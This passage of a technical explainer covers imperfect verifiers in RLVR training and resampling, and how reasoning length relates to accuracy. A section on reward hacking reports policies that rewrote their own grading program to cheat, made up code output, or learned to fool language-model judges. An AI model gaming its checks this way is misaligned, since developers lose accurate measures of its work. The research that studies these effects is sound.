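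False positives were also worse in style. In a separate experiment, prompts asked for a particular naming convention, short lines and functions, or a comment on every line. Programs that passed only the original tests followed these instructions less often than fully correct programs did, for every model and every style measure. False positives are therefore likely to be harder to read, which makes their bugs harder to find.

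### When another attempt does more harm than good

A wrong answer can do more harm than a correct one does good, as when a bug in accepted code becomes a security hole. In the running example, an accepted answer is correct 69% of the time. If a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth −c, returning an accepted answer is worthwhile only if 0.69 > 0.31c, which means c must be below about 2.25. If c is 4, the system should not answer at all. The number of attempts makes no difference, because precision is the same on each one.

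With a mixture of easy and hard tasks, precision falls from one attempt to the next. Stroebl and colleagues describe this with a simple model, using values they measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. The language model is right on 87% of samples for easy tasks, which make up 58% of the total, and 13% for hard ones. The verifier accepts every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. It therefore rejects about 10% of samples on easy tasks and 65% on hard ones, so a rejection is strong evidence that the task is hard. Working through the model gives:

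| Attempt | Chance that the task is easy | Accepted and correct | Accepted and wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 56% | 11% | 84% |
| 2 | 17% | 26% | 19% | 58% |
| 3 | 3% | 15% | 21% | 42% |

Each row assumes that the verifier rejected all earlier attempts. If the harm from a wrong program equals the benefit of a correct one, the third attempt does more harm than good. If the harm is four times the benefit, only the first attempt is worthwhile. If it is ten times the benefit, no attempt is worthwhile.

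Stroebl and colleagues simulated a system that returns the first passing program, using 200 samples for each HumanEval task. When a false positive did four times as much harm as a success did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models, even ignoring the cost of computation. When false positives did less harm, the best number was often higher, and it varied between models. False positives rose steeply with extra attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for Code Llama, a difference the researchers could not explain.

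### Stronger models write more convincing mistakes

A stronger model's passing answers are more often correct, but its wrong answers are also more likely to pass. Iyengar found that HumanEval's original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. A strong model's wrong programs are more likely to pass because they tend to be nearly right, but it writes few of them. Suppose a weak model is right on 10% of samples and the tests accept 2% of its wrong programs. Out of 1,000 programs, 100 correct and 18 wrong ones pass, so 15% of the passing programs are wrong. If a strong model is right on 80% of samples and the tests accept 30% of its wrong programs, only 7% of its passing programs are wrong.

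For verifiers that give scores, Iyengar traced the higher false positive rate to the choice of threshold. He used 19 reward models to score wrong MATH-500 answers from Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. With a fixed threshold, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often for 16 of the 19 reward models. When he set a separate threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, that happened for only 9 of the 19, about what chance would give. The reward models had given the larger model's answers higher scores whether they were right or wrong.

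A developer can therefore remove this effect by resetting the threshold whenever the answering model changes, but unit tests have no threshold to reset. In RLVR, the policy changes with every update, so a threshold that suits the base model may accept too many wrong answers later in training.

### Random errors slow training down

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, predict the effect of random errors on training from a single number:

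$$J=\text{true positive rate}-\text{false positive rate}.$$

J is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong answers equally often, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers more often than correct ones. The verifier in the running example has a J of 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8. Errors are random if their probability depends only on whether the answer is correct and if each check's error is independent of the others.

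With random errors, the expected reward in the example is 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for a wrong one. In a large GRPO group, the mean reward is 0.26 and the standard deviation is 0.44. The average advantage is therefore +1.46 for correct answers and −0.36 for wrong ones, compared with +2 and −0.5 under a perfect verifier. Training sometimes reinforces a wrong answer that the verifier accepted, but it penalises similar wrong answers nine times out of ten.

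Rad and colleagues turn this into an equation for the probability w that the policy answers a question wrongly. In the simplest case, with one kind of correct answer and one kind of wrong answer, it is

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(w)}\,w^2(1-w)^2,$$

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J sets the direction:

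- If J is above zero, w falls towards zero and the policy learns to answer correctly.
- If J is zero, there is no average movement in either direction.
- If J is below zero, w rises towards one and the policy unlearns what it knew.

The size of J affects only the speed of training. Rad and colleagues estimate that with a J of 0.5, training takes roughly twice as long to reach the same accuracy. In the running example, training could go well beyond the 69% ceiling on resampling with the same verifier, because training averages out the verifier's errors over many checks.

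To test the prediction, they trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and deliberately flipped some of the verifier's verdicts. The model scored 12.8% on a separate set of 594 problems before training. The table shows its pass@1 after 1,410 updates, averaged over five runs per setting.

| J | True positive rate | False positive rate | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 20% | 18.6% |
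| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.2% |

The direction of change matches the theory, including the collapse when J is only slightly negative. The experiments were too short to show whether the noisy runs would eventually catch up with the clean one.

At a J of 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives. The equation suggests that this is because nearly all the rewards are zero when the policy is rarely right and the verifier never accepts a wrong answer. The rewards then have a small standard deviation, which makes each success count for more. The equation predicts the reverse late in training, when false negatives keep the standard deviation from shrinking, which slows the removal of the last wrong answers.

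### The same J can mean different things for resampling

J also appears in Mukherjee and colleagues' analysis of resampling until the verifier accepts. If the model is right with probability p and the verifier accepts a share s of all samples, the final accuracy falls short of 100% by

$$(1-p)\left(1-\frac{p}{s}J\right).$$

In the example this is 0.8 × (1 − 0.77 × 0.8), or 0.31, which matches the 69% ceiling. But the formula also contains s, so verifiers with the same J can have very different ceilings. For a model that is right on 20% of samples:

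| True positive rate | False positive rate | J | Average draws until acceptance | Accuracy of the accepted answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 0.8 | 6.3 | 100% |
| 90% | 10% | 0.8 | 3.8 | 69% |
| 100% | 20% | 0.8 | 2.8 | 56% |

Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that training with any of these verifiers will reach the same final accuracy, as long as the errors are random. For resampling, the first verifier should be a much better choice than the others, even though it rejects a fifth of the correct answers.

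### How much random error training tolerates

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP and measured its average test score on 90 held-out problems. In one experiment, they reversed every test result for a whole group of responses with probability q. A reversal flips the sign of every advantage in the group, so the average advantage is 1 − 2q times the correct one. Late in training, the score was 0.890 with no reversals. It stayed within one point of that for q up to 20%, but was 2.0 points lower at 30% and much lower still at 40%. These estimates are uncertain, and the 95% interval at q = 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

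Reversing the results for individual responses did more damage. At a rate of 10%, which gives the same J as the running example, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.864. One likely reason is that individual errors give different rewards to responses that should get the same one. The policy should learn nothing from a group of eight wrong responses, but a verifier that accepts 10% of wrong answers will accept at least one in 57% of such groups. If it accepts only one, that response gets an advantage of +2.65. The effects of these errors on the policy cancel out on average, but they add noise to the updates.

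Some results don't fit the theory. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% after clean training. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although a J of 0.4 should only have slowed it down.

Training with random rewards, for which J is zero, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse. One explanation is that clipping in the training algorithm strengthens behaviors the Qwen model already had. Another is that the benchmark was in its pretraining data, since the model could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. The dispute is unresolved, but a rise in Qwen's score on an old benchmark is weak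 evidence that a verifier works.

### When the verifier always makes the same mistakes

Real verifiers often repeat their errors. A unit test that misses a bug will miss it every time, so checking the same program again during training doesn't average the error away. Suppose the verifier in the running example always accepts the same 10% of wrong answers and rejects the same 10% of correct ones. J is still 0.8 when measured on the base model's answers, but training can end very differently than it would if the errors were random.

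The difference is clearest with a divergence penalty of strength β, where the best policy reweights each response by the exponential of its expected reward divided by β. With random errors, the odds of a correct answer increase by a factor of exp(0.8/β) instead of exp(1/β). With repeated errors, every accepted answer gets the same factor, whether it is right or wrong. The accuracy of the best policy is:

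| Penalty strength β | Perfect verifier | Random errors | Repeated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 36% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 55% | 51% |
| 0.2 | 97% | 93% | 68% |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 100% | 69% |

Random errors lower accuracy for any fixed penalty, but weakening the penalty compensates for them. Rad and colleagues find a similar effect in their equations for GRPO, where a penalty makes the policy settle at an accuracy that depends on J. Repeated errors cap accuracy at 69% in training, as they do in resampling, because 69% of the answers the verifier accepts are correct and the penalty preserves that proportion.

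Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, nothing preserves that model's mix of right and wrong accepted answers. A policy that always gives a wrong but accepted answer earns as much reward as one that is always right. In Rad and colleagues' analysis, training concentrates on the rewarded approach that was most common at the start. Suppose 8% of all samples make the same mistake and are accepted, while six correct methods each produce 3%. The mistake is then the most common rewarded approach, so their equations predict that it will take over.

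That prediction treats each question separately, but a real model uses the same weights to answer thousands of questions, and a method that earns an undeserved reward on one may fail on the rest. The mistake is more dangerous if the verifier rewards the same habit on every question.

### Exploitable errors can stop or reverse learning

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately added repeated errors to an otherwise perfect verifier. They trained two small models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base, to add and subtract decimals, and compared the reward with the true accuracy throughout training.

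False negatives mostly slowed learning. When the verifier rejected correct answers in a common format, the policy stopped using that format and then caught up with clean training. Even a verifier that rejected every answer in English only delayed learning, though it also taught the models strange habits. Qwen learned to reply in Chinese, and OLMo learned to write responses that the language detector misclassified.

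False positives were worse. One verifier accepted answers that were close to the correct number. Within about 50 updates it accepted nearly every wrong answer, so almost all responses got the same reward and accuracy stopped improving. J fell nearly to zero during training, regardless of its starting value.

Two other verifiers accepted any response that contained a particular word. When the word was a polite opening, the policy added it and kept doing the arithmetic. When it was the name of a programming language, the policy started writing code and made up the code's output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% with the first word and 0.6% with the second, compared with 85.6% for clean training.

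The collapse to 0.6% shows the limits of J. Both verifiers accepted every correct answer, so J could never fall below zero, and the theory for random errors doesn't predict a collapse. That theory assumes all wrong answers are equally likely to pass. Here, a response with the rewarded word passed every time, while careful arithmetic without it passed only when the result was right. The policy therefore moved towards the rewarded style, which didn't involve doing arithmetic, so its arithmetic got worse.

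Egashira and colleagues explain the different outcomes by two properties of the rewarded feature. One is how often it appears before training. The other is its conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that responses containing it would get from a perfect verifier. In further tests with three-token phrases:

- common phrases with a positive conditional advantage tended to cause a plateau.
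- common phrases with a negative one caused a collapse.
- rare phrases with a negative one usually disappeared, because correct answers earned rewards without them.

The initial false positive rate can therefore be misleading. In another test, the verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the correct number. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, but the outcome was worse than when it accepted both sides, probably because the rewards pushed the policy to err systematically in one direction.

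Using a perfect verifier for every tenth update was enough to turn the plateaus into delays, but preventing a collapse required using one for every second update. In most cases the policy still learned to trigger the false positives, but it combined this with correct reasoning.

### Reward hacking with real verifiers

Planted errors make the mechanism clear, but they don't show how often it occurs in practice. Gupta and Joshi describe several cases with verifiers that nobody had deliberately weakened:

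- A policy trained against a language-model judge ended up giving the same stock phrase, with no solution, in 94% of its responses.
- Against another judge, five of ten training runs on MATH collapsed, mostly into empty responses.
- A policy that could modify the program that graded it cheated in 99.9% of its attempts, and its true pass@1 was 1.2%.
- On a logic task with a rule-based checker, the reward and the true score began to diverge after about 250 updates. The checker tested only the final labels, so the policy could list labels instead of finding the rule behind them.

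These are all examples of reward hacking. The last two show that replacing a learned judge with a program doesn't prevent it if the program checks something easier than the task, or if the policy can change the program.

Other repeated errors do little harm in training because the policy can't easily reproduce them. MBPP's original tests accept many wrong programs, which seriously limits resampling, but they caused only minor problems in a study cited by Gupta and Joshi that used them as the training reward. The errors raised the training reward by 8.4 points but hardly changed accuracy on held-out problems, and false positives did not become more common over 800 updates. A bug that slips past one task's tests doesn't give the policy a method for passing other tests.

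Resampling limits how often rare exploits are returned. If the base model writes a certain kind of deceptive response with probability p, the chance that best-of-N returns one is at most N × p, because at least one of the N samples must be of that kind. If p is one in a million and N is 100, that chance is at most one in 10,000. Training has no such limit, because once the policy samples an exploit and is rewarded for it, each update can make the exploit more common, until it appears in nearly every response.

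Before RLVR became common, Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied both best-of-N and reinforcement learning with learned reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Developers use these models' scores as a proxy for the quality they want. Optimising too hard for a high score can eventually make true performance worse, an effect that became known as over-optimisation.

Stroebl and colleagues later extended the idea to pass/fail verifiers for resampling, and Egashira and colleagues did the same for training. According to Gupta and Joshi, no theory yet predicts how exploitable errors affect GRPO the way J does for random errors. Defences are also at an early stage, as only seven of the studies Gupta and Joshi reviewed tested one against exploitable false positives during training, each on a single task or a few models.

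### Is a cheap verifier good enough?

Checking open-ended answers with the best available model is expensive, so developers have a strong reason to use a cheaper judge. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) tested cheaper judges on medical, financial and legal questions in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*. Each question had a rubric that listed weighted criteria for a good response, and a judge decided which criteria the response met. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with up to 12 different judges and had three frontier models score the results.

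Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight model, was the best overall choice of judge. The 8-billion-parameter policy trained with it scored, on average across all the tests, 1.0 point below the policy trained with the best judge for each test. Grading with Gemma cost 98.8% less than grading with the frontier models. On the medical questions, grading 1,000 tasks cost about $0.45 with Gemma and $133 with Claude Opus 4.6. A rule that favoured even cheaper judges saved 99.7% but lost 2.7 points on average. On the full medical test, it lost 6.2 points, and training achieved less than half of the available improvement.

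These results support using some cheap verifiers, but choosing one in advance is difficult. The researchers measured each judge's agreement with the frontier models using F1, which combines precision and the true positive rate. On the hard medical questions, Gemma 4 26B had an F1 of 0.76 and produced one of the best policies. Qwen3 8B, judging its own responses, also had an F1 of about 0.76, but its policy was worse after training than before. LFM2 24B, a weak judge with an F1 of 0.54, slightly improved the 8-billion-parameter policy on these questions but made the 1.7-billion-parameter one much worse.

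F1 is a poor guide partly because it is measured on a fixed set of responses, whereas in training the judge scores responses from a policy that is adapting to it. F1 also treats all criteria and all errors alike. GRPO learns from differences between responses to the same question, so an error does no harm if it affects every response in a group equally, but can do a lot if it consistently favours a bad response.

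The programming experiments in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* also show that a verifier can be too weak. A language model acted as the judge, predicting the results of unit tests instead of running them. The untrained policy scored 0.487, and training with the real tests raised this to 0.900. Training with a 30-billion-parameter judge raised it to 0.871, which is 93% of that improvement. A 4-billion-parameter judge raised it to only 0.704, about half of the improvement. Each judge had only one training run, but the gap between them is large.

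The cheap-verifier study does not rule out reward hacking. Plesner and colleagues selected the best judges after seeing the training results and did not run a dedicated test for exploitable errors. They also never trained a policy with the frontier models as judges, so the study doesn't measure how much accuracy a developer loses by not using them. Language models also produced the final scores, and they may share the training judge's weaknesses.

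Related experiments suggest that models can learn to exploit a judge's errors during training. Gupta and Joshi report that when a weak judge graded medical responses during training, the share of newly credited criteria that the response didn't actually meet rose from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend with a strong judge. In another study, policies trained with reasoning models as judges learned to write responses that also fooled the stronger judge used for evaluation.

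A low-priced verifier may therefore still be usable, but good agreement before training is not enough to trust it. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring its error rates on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training, and tracking a trusted score alongside the reward. If the reward keeps rising while the trusted score stalls or falls, the policy is probably learning to exploit the verifier.

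## Do longer responses give better answers?

Reasoning models write much longer responses than their base models and are usually more accurate. Whether the length deserves the credit depends on what is being compared:

- Training a model to reason at length usually raises its average accuracy.
- When one model answers the same problem many times, its longer responses tend to be right less often.
- Letting a model reason can work far better than making it answer at once, but the returns diminish, and further reasoning can replace a right answer with a wrong one.

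### Why responses lengthen during training

The average length of R1-Zero's responses grew from a few hundred tokens to roughly 10,000 over the first 8,000 training updates, although DeepSeek-AI never rewarded length. At about update 8,200, DeepSeek-AI raised the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both response length and accuracy jumped.

Responses don't always grow steadily longer during training. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys studies in which responses first got shorter while the model quickly picked up basic skills, then got longer as it slowly learned to plan and link its steps.

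One cause of the growth is that extra reasoning can find and fix mistakes. Another is that a correctness reward puts no price on tokens. Suppose a check takes c extra tokens and raises the chance of a correct answer by δ. If the reward deducted λ for every token, the check would be worthwhile only when

$$\delta>\lambda c.$$

A correctness reward sets λ to zero, so any improvement in the success rate raises the average reward, however many tokens it takes. In the running example, a 5,000-token check that raised success from 20% to 21% would still increase the average reward. A check that never changed the answer would leave the reward unchanged, so the reward provides no incentive to remove it.

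Many of a reasoning model's checks seem to be of this second type. Hu and colleagues cite work in which reflection mostly confirmed the answer a model already had. In the same work, training on examples with reflection made the model's first answer more accurate, so learning to reflect can help even if most individual reflections don't improve the answer.

### How GRPO's loss favours long wrong answers

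The training algorithm can also affect length. GRPO averages over the tokens in each response, so in a response of |o_i| tokens, each token has a weight proportional to

$$\frac{A_i}{|o_i|}.$$

A long wrong response therefore gets a smaller penalty per token than a short one. Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Know When to Stop*, describe a variant called Dr. GRPO that makes two changes. It divides by a constant C instead of the response's length, and, like *Olmo 3*, it doesn't divide the advantage by the standard deviation. Each token's weight becomes

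$$\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{C}.$$

Take the earlier group of eight responses with two correct, and suppose that some responses have 500 tokens and others 5,000. With C set to 5,000, the weights per token, in ten-thousandths, are:

| Response | GRPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 500 tokens | +34.6 | +1.5 |
| Correct, 5,000 tokens | +3.5 | +1.5 |
| Wrong, 500 tokens | −11.5 | −0.5 |
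| Wrong, 5,000 tokens | −1.2 | −0.5 |

The differences within each column matter more than the overall difference in size between the columns, which developers can offset by adjusting the learning rate. Under GRPO, a token in the short wrong response gets ten times the penalty of a token in the long one, so training discourages long mistakes less. GRPO also favours short correct responses over long ones, so the loss probably doesn't explain all of the growth in R1-Zero's response length, which continued as accuracy rose.

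DAPO instead corrects for length by dividing by the total number of tokens in the whole group, so a token's weight no longer depends on the length of its own response (described in Chen, Koenig and Dilkina, 2025, *LSPO*).

Lee and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model, Nemotron-4B, separately with GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 55.7% to 57.0% with GRPO and to 58.1% with Dr. GRPO. On AIME 2025, GRPO lowered accuracy slightly, from 46.1% to 45.4%, while Dr. GRPO raised it to 50.3%. Because Dr. GRPO changes two things, these results don't show how much the length correction contributed.

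### Does training for longer reasoning raise accuracy?

*Inference Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, a 2025 Microsoft study that predates most current models, found that models trained to use more inference compute did better on every task it examined. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) made a smaller comparison between two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, one trained to imitate worked solutions and the other trained with GRPO. The GRPO model averaged 39.3% on five benchmarks with 745 tokens per response, compared with 34.4% and 518 tokens for the imitation model. But on GPQA, the GRPO model used 40% more tokens and scored lower, at 29.8% compared with 34.3%.

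Training changes the content of the reasoning as well as its length, so these comparisons can't show how much of the gain comes from length. A better test is to keep the trained model and cut its reasoning short. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, did this as follows:

1. Have the model write its full chain of thought.
2. Cut the text at every line break, and also before the first line.
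3. At each cut, add a phrase that makes the model give its answer immediately, and compare the answer with the reference.

The accuracy (%) of two language models was:

| Model and benchmark | No reasoning | Full reasoning | Stopped at the first correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0 | 55.8 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0 | 58.3 | 91.7 |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3 | 64.4 | 84.7 |
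| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1 | 38.9 | 72.2 |

With the weights and questions held fixed, reasoning added 19 to 33 points. The benefit depends heavily on the task. On AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, reasoning added only 0.4 to 1.2 points for five models that read images. On MathVerse, which combines mathematics with diagrams, it raised one model's accuracy from 26.2% to 52.8%.

### Reasoning past a correct answer

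The last column of the table shows that models often reach the right answer and then abandon it. On AIME 2025, Qwen3 did so in a third of its responses. Caldarella and colleagues call this harmful overthinking, as opposed to verbose overthinking, where the model keeps writing but doesn't lose the answer.

No real system could achieve the accuracies in that column, because finding the first correct answer requires the reference answer. Like pass@k, the method counts a question as solved if any of many attempts is right. A model that guessed at random among four options at ten separate points would pick the right one at least once 94% of the time. Guessing can't explain all of the results, since AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and a random guess would rarely be right. Caldarella and colleagues also found harmful overthinking more often on free-form questions (24%) than on multiple-choice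 ones (11%), the opposite of what random guessing would produce.

A language model classified 4,842 cases from the image benchmarks by what went wrong. Most involved misreading the picture or faulty logic, and arithmetic was never the most common cause. One model correctly answered that krill would decrease if gulls disappeared from a food web. It then changed its answer to herring, even though herring increased in its own explanation.

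### Where a larger token budget helps

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested AI agents on cybersecurity tasks with different token budgets. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. If one doubling adds five points, for example, adding 20 points takes 16 times as many tokens.

Other tasks stop benefiting much sooner. *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, an article in The Decoder, reports that every model AISI tested on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, reached its maximum score within the standard budget. Extra tokens helped most when agents could check their own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit, and helped little when feedback was missing or came late.

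In those favourable cases, the agent can use a verifier while it works. It learns something new from a failed test, but not from rereading its own reasoning. Long tasks also need many tokens just to reach the end. According to The Decoder, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a human expert a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week-long task.

### Comparing responses to the same problem

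Models give longer and less accurate responses to harder problems, so comparing responses across problems can be misleading. Suppose a model solves an easy problem 85% of the time with 1,000 tokens and 95% with 2,000. It solves a hard one 10% of the time with 8,000 tokens and 30% with 16,000. Doubling the length helps on both problems. But accuracy averages 90% for the 1,000- and 2,000-token responses and 20% for the 8,000- and 16,000-token ones, so pooling the results makes length look harmful.

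*Know When to Stop* compares response lengths across problems of differing difficulty. Lee and colleagues drew 32 responses from Nemotron-4B for each of the 30 AIME 2024 problems and sorted all 960 into five groups by length. Accuracy fell with each increase in length. In a related analysis of hard problems, responses under 2,000 tokens were right 88% of the time, while those between 10,000 and 25,000 tokens were right 0.6% of the time. The short responses probably came from the easier problems.

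They also compared right and wrong responses of similar length. In the shortest group, wrong responses recalculated the same numbers about three times as often as right ones (14.6 compared with 4.9 times per 100 words). Length therefore can't fully explain the difference, but problem difficulty still could, because each group contains a mix of problems.

In *Re2*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) controlled for difficulty by drawing 128 responses to each problem and comparing responses to the same problem. They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on AMC 2023, and they tested DeepScaleR-1.5B, a reasoning model with extensive RLVR training, on AIME 2025. Longer responses were correct less often, both overall and within individual problems of different difficulty.

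When the researchers read responses of different lengths, they found that long ones usually contained a serious early mistake, such as choosing the wrong method. The mistake made the response both longer and likely to fail, so the extra tokens didn't necessarily cause the errors.

They tested this explanation by cutting wrong responses after 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of their length and having the model continue from each cut. The more of the wrong response the model kept, the further its accuracy fell below that of a fresh start. For most wrong responses, accuracy had already dropped substantially by the 20% mark, so starting again might help but stopping early wouldn't.

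### Teaching a model to start again

Wang, Xu and colleagues therefore trained models to choose between giving an answer and restarting. An answer earns 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A restart earns the estimated chance that a fresh attempt will succeed:

$$r_{\text{restart}}=P_c\,\frac{1-P_r^{\,R}}{1-P_r},$$

where P_c is the chance that an attempt ends in a correct answer, P_r is the chance that it ends in another restart, and R is the maximum number of restart rounds. The fraction adds up the chances of needing each round, which are 1, P_r, P_r² and so on.

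Suppose fresh attempts end in a correct answer 40% of the time, a wrong one 30% and another restart 30%, with up to three rounds. The expected reward for restarting is then 0.4 × (1 − 0.027)/0.7, or about 0.56. Restarting is therefore the better choice whenever the policy's chance of finishing correctly from the current point is below about 56%.

Training raised the rate of restarts from 0.5% to over 30%, and the resulting models were more accurate than those trained with DAPO on the same number of generated tokens. In effect, the model learns to do its own resampling. Training uses a verifier to estimate the value of a restart, but at inference the model has to detect without one whether an attempt is going badly.

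### One long response or several short ones?

A system with a fixed number of tokens can spend them on one long response or divide them among several short ones. Suppose it has 16,000 tokens for a question, and that a 2,000-token response is right 20% of the time. Eight short responses give these success rates:

| Way of choosing among eight short responses | Success |
|---|---|
| Pick one at random | 20% |
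| Use the verifier from the running example | 63% |
| Use a perfect verifier | 83% |

One long response needs no selector, so it is the better choice if it is right more than 63% of the time and only the imperfect verifier is available. Without a verifier or a vote to choose among them, the eight short responses have no advantage. They also don't help if the question can't be solved in 2,000 tokens, because all eight will be unfinished.

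Several short responses generated in parallel finish much sooner than one long response. At 50 tokens per second, one 16,000-token response takes 320 seconds, while eight parallel 2,000-token responses take 40 seconds plus the time for verification. The short responses also use somewhat less compute for the same number of tokens, because a standard language model relates each new token to all the earlier ones. The compute for this step grows with the square of the response's length, so eight short responses need about an eighth as much of it as the long one.

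In the PaLM 2 study described earlier, Snell and colleagues compared the two approaches at equal numbers of generated answers. They trained a model to revise its previous answers, then divided the budget between revising in sequence and sampling in parallel. Accuracy was highest on easy questions when the whole budget went into revisions, and on harder ones when it was split between the two. Sequential reasoning can also benefit from a selector. A simple chain of revisions turned about 38% of correct answers back into wrong ones, so the system used a vote or a verifier to choose among all the answers in the chain.

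AISI describes a similar trade-off for agents. Using the budget on one long attempt lets an agent work for longer, while dividing it among parallel attempts raises the chance that at least one succeeds. In cybersecurity, the successful attempt is often easy to identify because an exploit either works or doesn't.

Restarting falls between the two approaches because the attempts happen one after another but each starts from scratch. Wang, Xu and colleagues report that their models were more accurate than majority voting with the same inference compute. Restarting takes longer, however, because each new attempt can begin only after the previous one has gone wrong.

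### Putting a price on length

Developers can shorten responses by adding a length term to the reward. DAPO penalizes only responses near or over the maximum length. With a limit of 20,000 tokens and a 4,000-token buffer, a response of up to 16,000 tokens gets no penalty, one of 18,000 gets −0.5, and one over the limit gets −1. This discourages responses that run out of space without shortening ordinary ones.

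Kimi 1.5, a Chinese reasoning model, was trained with a length term that compares each response with the others in its group:

$$\ell_i=0.5-\frac{L_i-L_{\min}}{L_{\max}-L_{\min}},$$

where L_i is the response's length. A correct response gets a reward of 1 + αℓ_i, so the shortest gets 1 + 0.5α and the longest 1 − 0.5α, where α sets the strength of the term. A wrong response gets αℓ_i if that is negative and zero otherwise, so a short wrong answer earns no bonus.

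When every response in a group is wrong, combining this reward with GRPO trains the policy only to write less, even though it may need longer responses to solve those questions. For example, if four wrong responses have 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 5,000 tokens, plain GRPO wouldn't update the policy, because every reward is zero. With the length term, the longest response gets −0.5α and the others still get zero. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancels α, so the longest response gets an advantage of −1.73 however small α is.

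Wang, Li and colleagues saw length rewards fail in two ways. When they used a reward that followed a cosine curve, the training reward kept rising while responses became drastically shorter. The resulting model scored 63.4% on MATH-500 with 291 tokens per response, compared with 78.2% and 536 tokens for plain GRPO. They found that the model had largely stopped reasoning and was trying to recall answers. When they used another length penalty, both the reward and the response length collapsed.

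Their alternative pays for concision only when the answer is correct:

$$\hat R_i=R_i\,[1+\alpha c_i(s+d)].$$

R_i is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c_i is a concision score from a separate model. The term s shrinks during training, and d is larger for questions that the policy solves more often, so the incentive to be brief is stronger on easier questions. Because every wrong answer gets zero, groups with no correct answer don't push the policy towards brevity. On Qwen2.5-7B, this method used 19.9% fewer tokens than plain GRPO and raised accuracy by about three percentage points, or 8.1% in relative terms.

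Lee and colleagues tested a simpler bonus for short correct answers. The shortest correct response in each group received a bonus of 0.2, and a correct response twice as long received 0.1. Average accuracy was almost the same as with GRPO (56.9% compared with 57.0%). But accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 61.8% to 58.5%, below the model's score before training, and the model was worse at correcting its own wrong answers.

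### Rewarding useful reflection

Lee and colleagues' main method, DASH, is meant to remove unhelpful reflection instead of shortening everything. It divides each response at the points where the model commits to an answer. Tokens get a positive advantage if their segment ends in a correct answer and a negative advantage if it ends in a wrong one. If the model reaches the right answer and then abandons it, training can reward the first part of the response and penalise the second.

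Adding DASH to Dr. GRPO raised average accuracy from 58.1% to 59.5%, although accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 50.3% to 47.5%. The model abandoned its approach 41% less often, but its responses were almost exactly as long as before. This suggests that a developer can improve how a model uses its reasoning without shortening it.

Chen, Koenig and Dilkina use response length only to choose training questions. Their method first drops questions that the policy always or never solves. It then keeps those whose average response length is in the shortest 30% or between the 65th and 95th percentiles. With GRPO and the same 24 hours of training, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy on three benchmarks from 37.5% to 38.7%. Including the questions with the longest responses made the results worse.

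### Early stopping and effort settings

A system can also save tokens without retraining the model. Caldarella and colleagues tested a rule that checks the model's current answer after each line of reasoning and stops once the answer has stayed the same for K lines in a row. The averages for models that read images were:

| Rule | Accuracy | Lines of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No early stopping | 66.5% | 17.2 |
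| Stop after 5 unchanged answers | 64.3% | 8.9 |
| Stop after 2 unchanged answers | 63.2% | 5.1 |

Halving the reasoning lowered the score by 2.2 points, and cutting it by 70% lowered the score by 3.3. The stopping rule did not reduce harmful overthinking, probably because an answer that stays the same isn't necessarily right. Stopping early can also prevent the model from correcting a mistake. The line counts don't include the extra computation needed to extract an answer after each line.

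According to Raschka, most current reasoning models have effort settings that let a user or developer choose how much the model reasons. The lowest possible setting is no reasoning at all. For MM-Eureka, one of the models in *Thinking Past the Answer*, turning reasoning off would lower accuracy by only 0.7 points on AI2D but by 9.6 points on MathVerse. Using a single setting for every question therefore either wastes tokens or loses accuracy.

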